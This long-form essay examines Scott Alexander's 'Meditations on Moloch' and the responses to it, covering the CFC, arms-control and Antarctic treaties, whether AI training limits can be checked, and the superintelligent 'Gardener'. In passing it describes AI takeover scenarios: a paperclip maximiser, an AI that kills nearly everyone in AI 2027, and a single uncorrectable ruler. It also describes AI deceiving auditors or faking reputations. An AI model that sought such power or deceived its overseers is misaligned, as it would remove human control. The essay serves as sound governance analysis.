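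In his Nintil blog post replying to the essay, José Luis Ricón doubts that the surplus will run out. Women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, so population growth there isn't about to push people back to subsistence. He is right about people, but software can multiply much faster. A company with enough chips and electricity can already start thousands of copies of an AI agent. Ricón replies that laws could restrain copied minds as they restrain people now, which makes the argument depend on coordination again.

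Nearly all the retellings keep coordination as a brake on Moloch, but they rarely name the other three brakes. Boeree comes close to describing them on Hear This Idea. She says modern society is on a "carbon binge", living well on oil that took millions of years to form. Alexander makes the same point with a dead whale. She and her host also discuss two reasons companies haven't taken over the world: people need about 20 years to become productive, and large firms waste much of their effort on hierarchy and status. She expects groups of AI agents to escape most of these limits.

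Popular accounts tend to leave out Alexander's point that these brakes are largely luck. He thinks much of our protection has come from abundant resources and the limits of the human body, and that as those weaken, we will have to rely more on treaties and laws. Someone who hears only about coordination might think that good institutions have protected us so far and that we need a few more.

### A little decency

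Ricón's main complaint is that Alexander underestimates people. He begins by imagining a citizen of the country of electric shocks who tells the family over dinner that the whole system is nonsense. The relatives are supposed to kill the speaker, but they don't, because the speaker is family. They tell friends they trust, and the news spreads until nobody enforces the rules.

This is a good answer to an assurance game because it changes what people expect of each other. But it assumes that nobody reports the idea. If each of a hundred listeners has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of them does is only 37 per cent.

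Ricón also points out that real prisoners often escape the prisoner's dilemma. He cites Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange (2013), who had inmates of a German women's prison and a group of students play it. When both players moved at once, 56 per cent of the inmates cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of the students. The podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked whether the essay ignores Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture makes people cooperate, and Robert Frank, who has argued that emotions such as guilt make people trustworthy.

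People are kinder than the simplest theory predicts, but their kindness depends on how others behave. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would put into a shared pot for each amount the others might put in. About half gave more if others gave more, while nearly a third gave nothing whatever the others did. When people like these play together repeatedly, the generous ones notice the freeloaders and cut back. Fehr and Gächter found that contributions fell towards zero over ten rounds, but rose when players could pay to fine each other.

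Ricón claims that the essay fails if people are only 95 per cent selfish. At least in the lake example, the farmers would have to be a good deal kinder than that, or have another reason to cooperate, which Ricón provides with a contract. Every farmer promises to run a filter, but the promise binds nobody until all thousand have signed. After that, a court fines anyone who breaks it. Mike can no longer refuse and enjoy clean water at his neighbours' expense, because without his signature there is no pact and he earns nothing. If he signs, he earns $700.

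The weakness is that every farmer has a veto. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them do is only 37 per cent. Ricón considers a stubborn farmer who demands payment for his signature. An unfair deal in which each of the others paid him $100 a month would still clean the lake, and would leave him with $100,600 a month and them with $600 each.

The farmers could also let the pact take effect with fewer signatures. Any pact with more than 300 members leaves everyone better off than if nobody filtered, even those who pay for filters. But if 990 signatures are enough, members earn $690 and outsiders $990, so everyone hopes to be one of the ten who stay out.

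Small groups can often manage without a court. Boeree calls gossip "a very powerful anti-Moloch tool", because in a small tribe word soon gets round about anybody who takes too much. Hear This Idea recommends the standard work on the subject, Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). One of Ostrom's cases is Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best spots. They began drawing lots for starting places each September and moving along one place every day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to spot because a boat in the wrong place blocked someone who was due there.

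Boeree's two ways out of a trap are to change the rules and to change the players. The Alanya fishers changed the rules themselves, but they also needed enough goodwill to agree on a system and defend each other's turns. Ricón similarly wants contracts and some altruism, so he and Boeree disagree less than his title suggests. They differ mostly in how optimistic they are. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that her optimism depends partly on how well she slept, while Ricón thinks current traps are manageable and that future historians will write about them.

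Greenberg asked Boeree for a trap that people had escaped from below, by refusing to take part, and she suggested the end of slavery. He replied that ending it in the United States had taken force. In Britain, persuasion and force worked together, as campaigners won enough support to change the law, which was then enforced against those they hadn't persuaded. Hundreds of thousands of Britons gave up slave-grown sugar in the 1790s, but the slave trade continued until Parliament banned it in 1807, and the navy then spent decades stopping slave ships. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years.

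### Three treaties

Ricón's contract relies on a court, which countries in an arms race don't have. It is therefore important to Boeree's case that governments have held back with nobody above them to enforce the deal. She gives the same three successful examples in both interviews: the Montreal Protocol, the cut in nuclear warheads and the Antarctic Treaty.

In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs, a family of cheap and stable gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The gases were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Any country that gave them up would bear the cost, while the whole world would share the benefit, so the problem looks like the one in the lake example.

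In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the planned cuts in CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country made them, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If every country joined, the benefits would be about $3.6 trillion. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, therefore had good reason to act alone. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was working on substitutes that it could sell instead, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

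Negotiators still had to win over countries with less to gain. They used a version of Ricón's contract, under which the protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had joined. Members also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with outsiders, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

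Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. A UN scientific panel reported in January 2023 that members had phased out almost 99 per cent of the banned substances, and expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Boeree calls the problem "by and large" a thing of the past, which is a fair description of the phase-out, but the ozone layer has not yet recovered.

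Someone did break the ban on CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012, and a second team later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again. The system worked because the gas mixes into the air, where scientists anywhere can measure it, but they took about six years to report the increase.

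Boeree says the number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from a peak of about 60,000 to 12,000 or 13,000. Waite puts the peak at 63,000 in 1985, and the Federation of American Scientists puts it at about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted roughly 12,200 at the start of 2025, of which about 9,600 were in military stockpiles and most of the rest were waiting to be dismantled.

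The superpowers could make such large cuts because they had so many weapons to spare. A country that gives up its 20,000th warhead loses almost nothing, even if its rival cheats a little. The two sides could also check each other's compliance. After the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. New START, a 2010 treaty, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each to carry out up to 18 inspections a year.

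But treaties explain only part of the fall in nuclear arsenals. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days, without a treaty or inspections. Neither wanted the weapons much by then, and Bush worried about who would control the Soviet ones if the country broke up. This looks more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma.

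Boeree admitted in 2023 that the treaties were weakening, and they have weakened further since. The United States had already left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no agreed limit on the two largest arsenals. China has been adding about 100 warheads a year. The world still has far fewer nuclear weapons than in 1986, but arms control treaties have become poor examples of lasting agreements.

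On Hear This Idea, Boeree also praises Argentina for leaving the nuclear race and accepting a short-term risk. But its rival Brazil gave up its own nuclear ambitions at about the same time, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency whose inspectors still check the nuclear material in both.

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it now has 58 members. They may not use Antarctica for military purposes, and each of the main members can inspect any base at any time. Seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. In 1952, Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party. The treaty froze the claims, which let countries keep them but not strengthen them.

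Countries at first gave up little by not mining Antarctica, since no one could make money from minerals under kilometres of ice. When mining began to seem possible in the 1980s, governments negotiated rules that would have allowed it, but Australia and France refused to sign. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed to ban mining instead. After 2048, any of the main members can ask for a review of the ban.

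The sea around Antarctica is a better test because people can make money there. Fishing fleets catch krill, small shrimp-like animals that whales and penguins eat, under a separate agreement from 1980. In 2024 the agreement's members failed to renew a rule that spread the catch over several areas. The next season the fleets reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery had to close early. The limit held, but the members have found it much harder to agree on krill than on minerals, which nobody was mining.

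### Could anyone check a limit on AI training?

In all three of Boeree's cases, it turned out that countries lost fairly little by holding back, and they could check on each other. AI training meets the second condition better than the first.

| | What holding back cost | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Little, once there were substitutes | Air samples and trade records |
| **Warheads** | Little, because both sides had too many | Satellites and inspectors |
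| **Antarctica** | Little, because mining didn't pay | Inspectors free to visit any base |
| **AI training** | Possibly a great deal | Chips are easy to count, but what they are doing is hard to see |

A developer that accepted a limit could still sell its existing models and build specialised systems such as AlphaFold, but neither would replace a more capable general model the way a new refrigerant replaced CFCs. Developers also have no useless surplus to give up, since they expect each better model to earn them more. Only people who see a serious danger in the next model would consider the limit a small sacrifice.

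Checking is more promising. The largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and enough electricity to supply a town. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for governments to find out how a country uses such chips. One relies on security features inside the chips and two on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to beat several at once. But engineers have yet to build many of the devices, let alone test them against a government that wants to cheat.

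Inspectors also have to protect the secrets of the companies they inspect. Greenberg and Boeree discussed a possible solution, the zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston worked out how to do this for warheads. The owner secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of the pattern that a real warhead makes when neutrons pass through it. A real warhead then fills in the negative and leaves a uniform reading that reveals nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspector decides at random which detector goes with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare a special negative for a fake.

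A developer could in principle prove in a similar way that a training run had stayed within a limit. But with current methods, the proof takes far more computation than the run itself, which rules it out for the largest models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

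Rough arithmetic shows why the number is so small. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned total. But a country that hid a hundred such clusters and linked them could reach it in less than three weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to track small groups of chips as well as giant data centres, and many chips are already in use around the world.

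A fixed limit also gets weaker with time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer four years into the treaty could do with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken 64 times as many when it began. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into more efficient methods. That would be much harder to check, because a research idea doesn't need a large data center.

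Safety rules inside companies need a different kind of check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of outside scrutiny, from a limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A treaty between rivals would need something close to the top level, which Brundage and colleagues don't think anyone can deliver yet.

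Inspectors would also have to be fast. Six years was soon enough to catch the CFC-11 cheats because the ozone layer changes slowly. But a secret AI training run might be over in a few months, and six years is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

Governments have one strong means of enforcement. The most advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so countries that signed a treaty could cut off those that refused, as members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading CFCs with non-members. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, but it did so to stay ahead and didn't offer to lift the restrictions in return for a shared limit. China has responded by trying to make its own chips, and the more it succeeds, the less effective a threat to withhold them will be in later negotiations.

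## The superintelligent ruler at the end of the essay

Treaties work best when countries have little to lose by signing. Alexander doubts that any human arrangement can hold forever, so in the last third of the essay he looks to a superintelligence that shares human values, rules the whole universe and never lets a competitor arise. He calls it a Gardener because he considers a garden the opposite of a trap.

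In one version of the essay's opening, Alexander says the idea came from reading Ginsberg's poem, *On Gnon* by the philosopher Nick Land, and *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, all in that month. They began to seem like three attempts to make the same point. The retellings usually keep Ginsberg's demon but leave out Land and Bostrom, whose ideas supply most of the ending.

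### The case for a Gardener

Alexander doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes like this:

1. Competition, left alone, eventually strips away everything that doesn't help the competitors win.
2. The people and institutions that try to control it are competing too.
3. Only something above all the competitors could end it.
4. People are going to build a superintelligence soon in any case.
5. So they should build one that values what people value.

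If nobody manages this, he sees two possible endings. In the first, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, takes over. In the second, from the economist Robin Hanson, people copy their minds into computers, and the copies edit themselves to compete better until art and love are gone. Bostrom adds that consciousness might go as well, if minds without it could do the same work using fewer resources, which would leave a busy economy with nobody to enjoy it.

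Only Hanson's future comes from competition. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser has no rivals left, and the problem is that it has the wrong goal, as with Tegmark's traveller who misses Austin and keeps going. A Gardener would prevent Hanson's future, but trying to build one could produce a paperclip maximiser instead.

It also isn't obvious that competition strips away everything. In an essay from his 2024 series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this depends on how much of a handicap each value is. Suppose two countries start at the same size. One reinvests all it can and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends a hundredth of that investment on art and grows by 2.97 per cent. After a century the country with art is only 3 per cent smaller than its rival, and after a thousand years it is still three-quarters of its rival's size.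 Alexander's fear makes more sense for minds that can copy themselves. If such minds could double their numbers every month, and the art lovers among them gave up a hundredth of that growth, after ten years they would be little more than half as numerous as their rivals.

The claim that human control fails is the most familiar part of the argument. A government can stop farmers from polluting a lake, but politicians themselves compete for votes, and countries compete with each other.

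The essay takes its solution to destructive competition from Bostrom's book. A machine that could design a better machine might start a loop of improvements so fast that one system got far ahead of everything else and could then suppress competition permanently. Alexander writes that if several systems were likely to do this at once, "we would be super-doomed". His hope therefore depends on a single winner. So far the leading developers have stayed within months of each other, though a fast enough loop could make a lead of a few weeks decisive.

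Scott Alexander says very little about how anyone would give the superintelligence human values. He spends more of the essay on people who think humans should obey the forces he wants to overthrow.

### The quarrel over Gnon

Land is a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later became a leading figure in neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that developed on blogs. "Gnon", from the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" in reverse, is his name for whatever is behind the laws of nature and selection. As Alexander summarises him, Land thinks that societies break these laws when, for instance, they feed people who could never survive on their own, and that decline is the fair punishment.

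Alexander agrees that selection is powerful, but he doesn't see why anyone should be guided by it. Some wasps paralyse a caterpillar and lay their eggs inside it, and the young eat it alive. The habit spread because it helped the wasps reproduce, which doesn't make it good. Similarly, Alexander argues that even if patriarchy made a country stronger by keeping women at home to raise workers and soldiers, that would have no bearing on whether women should have to live that way.

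Obedience doesn't guarantee safety either. Land is fond of a Kipling poem that includes the line "If you don't work you die", and Alexander replies that people who do work also die. A country that gives up compassion to become stronger can still lose to one that has given up more.

Alexander thinks Land understands nearly everything but misses the final point, the orthogonality thesis, which is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, the most intelligent product of competition might care about nothing we would recognise as worthwhile, and Land has no reason to look forward to it.

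insurrealist thinks Land has an answer. Agents with quite different goals all find it useful to have resources, knowledge and room to act. An agent could adopt these as its final goals, much as a company can end up making money for its own sake, and then it would not need anyone to give it values. This is a plausible account of how a power-hungry machine might arise. It is a poor reason to welcome one, and Carlsmith asks whether an admirer of strength would still cheer if strength won in the form of "grey goo eating your mother". (He thinks very few of today's enthusiasts for faster AI would go as far as Land.)

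Another neoreactionary blogger, Warg Franklin, proposed a compromise. He wanted a walled society with strong traditions and a powerful central authority, which would keep capitalism, war, evolution and the spread of ideas under human control. Alexander says he may agree with this more than he has ever agreed with anyone, and then explains why it would fail. The people outside the wall wouldn't follow the rules, and the society could lose to them, copy them, or spend more and more of its wealth on the wall. Alexander imagines the society giving up research on "strong AI", among other things, so the essay already contains an argument against one country stopping AI research alone.

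### From cure to sacrifice

The essay presents a superintelligence with human values as the solution to Moloch, while most retellings present the race to build a superintelligence as the latest example of the problem.

| | What part AI plays | What could beat Moloch |
|---|---|---|
| **Alexander's essay** | The last trap, or the way out of all of them | A superintelligence with human values |
| **Boeree's TED talk** | The prize in a dangerous race | Regulation, and leaders willing to give up some success |
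| **Tegmark on Fridman's podcast** | A technology its builders may lose control of | A joint pause, then AI that people can understand |
| **Boeree on Clearer Thinking** | One trap among many | Treaties, social norms and better ways to coordinate |

Moment's *Beware the Fires of Moloch*, a magazine article about the many uses of the name, presents the essay as a warning that AI could become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. The essay does contain that warning, but it also expresses hope about AI. The passage Moment quotes, about handing over all our technology and civilisation, comes just after the essay's description of Hanson's future, where the danger is an economy of competing minds and not one machine out of control. Waite's title, *How to kill Moloch*, is close to Alexander's line that something on our side could "kill Moloch dead". But Alexander meant an AI, and Waite counts the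 AI race among the things Moloch causes.

Parts of the ending survive. Tegmark keeps Alexander's hope for the technology but changes the timing, and Boeree keeps the idea of one god defeating another. Alexander writes that "only another god can kill Moloch", and on Clearer Thinking Boeree describes WinWin as powerful enough to slap Moloch down when it gets "too big for its boots". But her god is an attitude people can adopt, while Alexander's is a machine somebody has to build. She calls WinWin her "hand-wavy solution" and expects the "hive mind" to find a proper one, which is nearly the opposite of relying on Alexander's Gardener. The Win-Win episode with MacAskill, on life after superintelligence, is closer to Alexander's subject.

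At the end of the essay, Alexander writes that "we are going to lift something to Heaven" without saying who "we" are. This weakness became easier to see as companies began working on superintelligence. Those building it turned out to be competing companies and governments, and he had already argued that nobody inside a competition can be trusted to protect what the competition destroys.

The prospect of a Gardener also makes the race worse. If the first to finish rules forever, coming second is worth very little, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues that kind of enmity makes the winner careless. OpenAI's founders were already thinking this way in September 2017, when Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He said they all feared that Hassabis might create one, and he objected to a plan that could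 have let Musk do so. The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

In December 2015, Alexander criticised the newly founded OpenAI in a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*, for planning to share its research with everyone. He imagined a careful Dr Good and a careless Dr Amoral with the same designs. Dr Good would stop to test them, so Dr Amoral would switch his machine on first. The most careless person in the world would then set the pace. Boeree made the same argument eight years later in her TED talk, which drew on Alexander's 2014 essay.

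### Build it carefully, or wait?

People who share Alexander's fear of Moloch can therefore disagree about what to do. Some conclude that the most careful developer should hurry, because somebody will build a superintelligence anyway, while others think everyone should stop.

An example shows where they disagree. Suppose that if the most careful company builds a superintelligence now, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will share human values. If everyone waits and researchers use the time well, the chance rises to 80 per cent. But if the careful company waits and somebody less careful breaks the pause, the chance falls to 20 per cent.

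| Chance that the pause holds | Chance of a good outcome if the careful company waits | If it builds now |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 65% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 50% |

With these numbers, waiting is better only if the pause is more likely than not to hold. The disagreement is mostly about Alexander's fourth step, that superintelligence is coming soon in any case, because it implies that a pause won't hold. The result also depends on the other figures. If the careless builder had a 40 per cent chance of success instead of 20, the careful company should wait if the pause had more than a 25 per cent chance of holding. If researchers would learn nothing during the pause, waiting could never be better than building now.

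The image of Moloch creates a problem for both camps. People who want a pause weaken their own case if they describe Moloch as irresistible, because an irresistible force would also break a pause. Tegmark can avoid this because he thinks that racers who understood the danger would want to stop. People who want to build carefully have to explain how a company can be careful in a race too fierce for anyone to pause. If competition cut the careful company's chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent, the company should wait for any pause with more than about a 17 per cent chance of holding.

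Alexander thinks outsiders would overwhelm a single society that gave up strong AI, but he also says that a truly effective world government would soon end arms races. He doesn't ask whether a weaker arrangement could maintain a worldwide ban for ten years, which is all most supporters of a pause would need.

### "Why does he have to go transhumanist?"

One popular discussion did cover the ending, and the hosts didn't like it. The philosopher Tamler Sommers and the psychologist David Pizarro spent most of a nearly two-hour episode of their podcast, Very Bad Wizards, on the essay in September 2021. The episode's title, *Granite Cocks vs Robot Overlords*, contrasts a phrase from Ginsberg's poem with Alexander's solution. In their description of the episode, they ask, "And oh no, why does he have to go transhumanist at the end?!" Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits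 of human bodies and minds, and Alexander says in the essay that he is one.

This was more than a year before ChatGPT, when a listener could still treat superintelligence as an embarrassing turn into science fiction. Many people who admire the first half of the essay probably feel the same way about its ending. But the ending follows from the beginning unless one of the steps is wrong, so a reader who accepts the fish-farming example but rejects the superintelligent ruler has to identify the faulty step.

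Sommers and Pizarro suspect that the essay's picture of human nature leaves out the work of Henrich and Frank. Frank would question whether competition strips away decency. In an experiment he published with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993, strangers talked for up to half an hour, played a prisoner's dilemma once, and predicted each other's moves. More than half of the people they expected to defect did so, compared with about a quarter of all the players. If honest people can recognise each other, they can deal with each other and prosper.

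This is a good objection to the essay's account of business and politics. It is weaker for machines, because people judge each other by faces, voices and reputations, and a capable AI could learn to fake all three.

Very Bad Wizards also asks whether Alexander is "a little too friendly" to Land's "neo-social Darwinism". Alexander firmly rejects Land's conclusion, comparing it to setting free a monster that will eat everybody, but he is friendly to the premises. He repeats Land's complaint that welfare encourages the wrong people to have children, then argues only about whether we should obey Gnon, not about whether the complaint is true. A reader could come away thinking that cruelty makes societies stronger and that only a superintelligence can save us from having to choose it, which is a large concession for an essay that offers little evidence for it.

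Arkimedz found that around 1900 a group of writers called the Munich Cosmic Circle used "Moloch" for a person ruled by cold rationalism. In that sense, the Gardener, the superintelligent ruler, is the most likely Moloch in the essay.

### One ruler, forever

Alexander raises the danger of a single ruler before his critics do. Halfway through the essay, he considers monarchy. A king with no rivals is free to do what is best, but everyone then depends on one man's whims, and Alexander gives Caligula as a warning. Without any central authority, people are stuck in every trap that competition creates, but with perfect coordination "you risk Stalin". He calls this a really hard problem and moves on.

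By the end he has chosen. Carlsmith's verdict is that Alexander "will risk Stalin, at least substantially".

Alexander answers that the Gardener wouldn't be a Stalin, because it would want what humans want. He says he isn't asking for the job himself. He also denies that the plan is arrogant, because he thinks it is more arrogant to expect nature to make an exception for us, or to expect a wall to keep it out.

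This makes the outcome depend entirely on getting the superintelligence's values right. Unlike Stalin, who needed generals, policemen and officials and died in 1953, a superintelligence would need no supporters and wouldn't grow old. That would free it from competition, as Alexander wants, but it would also remove most of what has brought human tyrannies to an end. The result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is a reason for caution, because under a Gardener no voter or rival could correct a goal that left something out.

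It isn't clear whose values the machine should have, either. insurrealist points out that people hold contradictory values, and that a ruler who speaks for humanity can treat opponents as enemies of humanity. The blogger also doubts that perfect coordination always benefits those being coordinated. People in a well-run world might be like the fungus that leafcutter ants grow in their nests. The ants and the fungus are very productive together, but by one biologist's account the ants take the whole gain. The fungus can barely reproduce without the ants and needs their antibiotics to survive.

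Ginsberg was less sure than Alexander that Moloch had to die. In *Footnote to Howl*, he calls even "the Angel in Moloch" holy. *Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue that discusses Alexander's god, takes its epigraph from that poem.

A ruler could have a narrower job than the Gardener. Steve, as King of the Lake, only has to make sure the filters stay on; he doesn't need to tell anyone how to raise fish. Tegmark described a similar AI in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), a "gatekeeper" whose only job is to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Bostrom calls a world with a single highest authority a "singleton", which could be a democratic world government with no AI. A ruler with one task could do less damage if its values were slightly wrong, but people would have to get out of their other traps by themselves.

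### What Alexander has written since

Alexander has grown more interested in slowing AI down but still thinks humanity needs it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, from April 2023, he argued that no country gained lasting dominance by being first with electricity, cars or computers. AI would be different only if it led quickly to superintelligence, and then finishing first wouldn't help a country that couldn't control the result.

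That October, in *Pause For Thought*, he reviewed the arguments over pausing AI. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent. But he thought that without AI, humanity had a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot, but he worried about a permanent ban. This is a more cautious version of the essay's ending, with AI still the most likely solution to humanity's other problems.

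Alexander's figures allow a rough estimate of how long a pause could be worthwhile. If the other dangers add up to 50 per cent over a century and stay constant, they come to about 0.7 per cent a year. Assuming a steep decline is as bad as extinction, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk from 20 to 19.4 per cent. A ten-year pause would have to cut it to about 14 per cent, and a thirty-year pause to 1.5 per cent. He expects the other dangers to take generations to build up, so the early years of a pause should add less risk than this. By his own numbers, he should accept a pause of several years if researchers could use it to make AI even moderately safer.

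Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, who credit him with making it readable. It has two endings. In one, an American company keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust, because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, builds a successor it can understand, and ends up with an obedient superintelligence.

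The second ending is the closest thing to a Gardener in Alexander's later work, but it is less comforting than the original. In 2014 Alexander wanted the machine to serve humanity. In the scenario he co-wrote eleven years later, the machine obeys a small committee of officials and executives, and the text raises the question of who would then rule the future.

Scott Alexander wrote about the race again in November 2025, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would change America's position by only a percent or two, far less than selling China advanced chips would. Those rules were fairly light, such as requirements to publish safety plans and test models. A pause of several years would reduce America's lead much more, unless China paused too.
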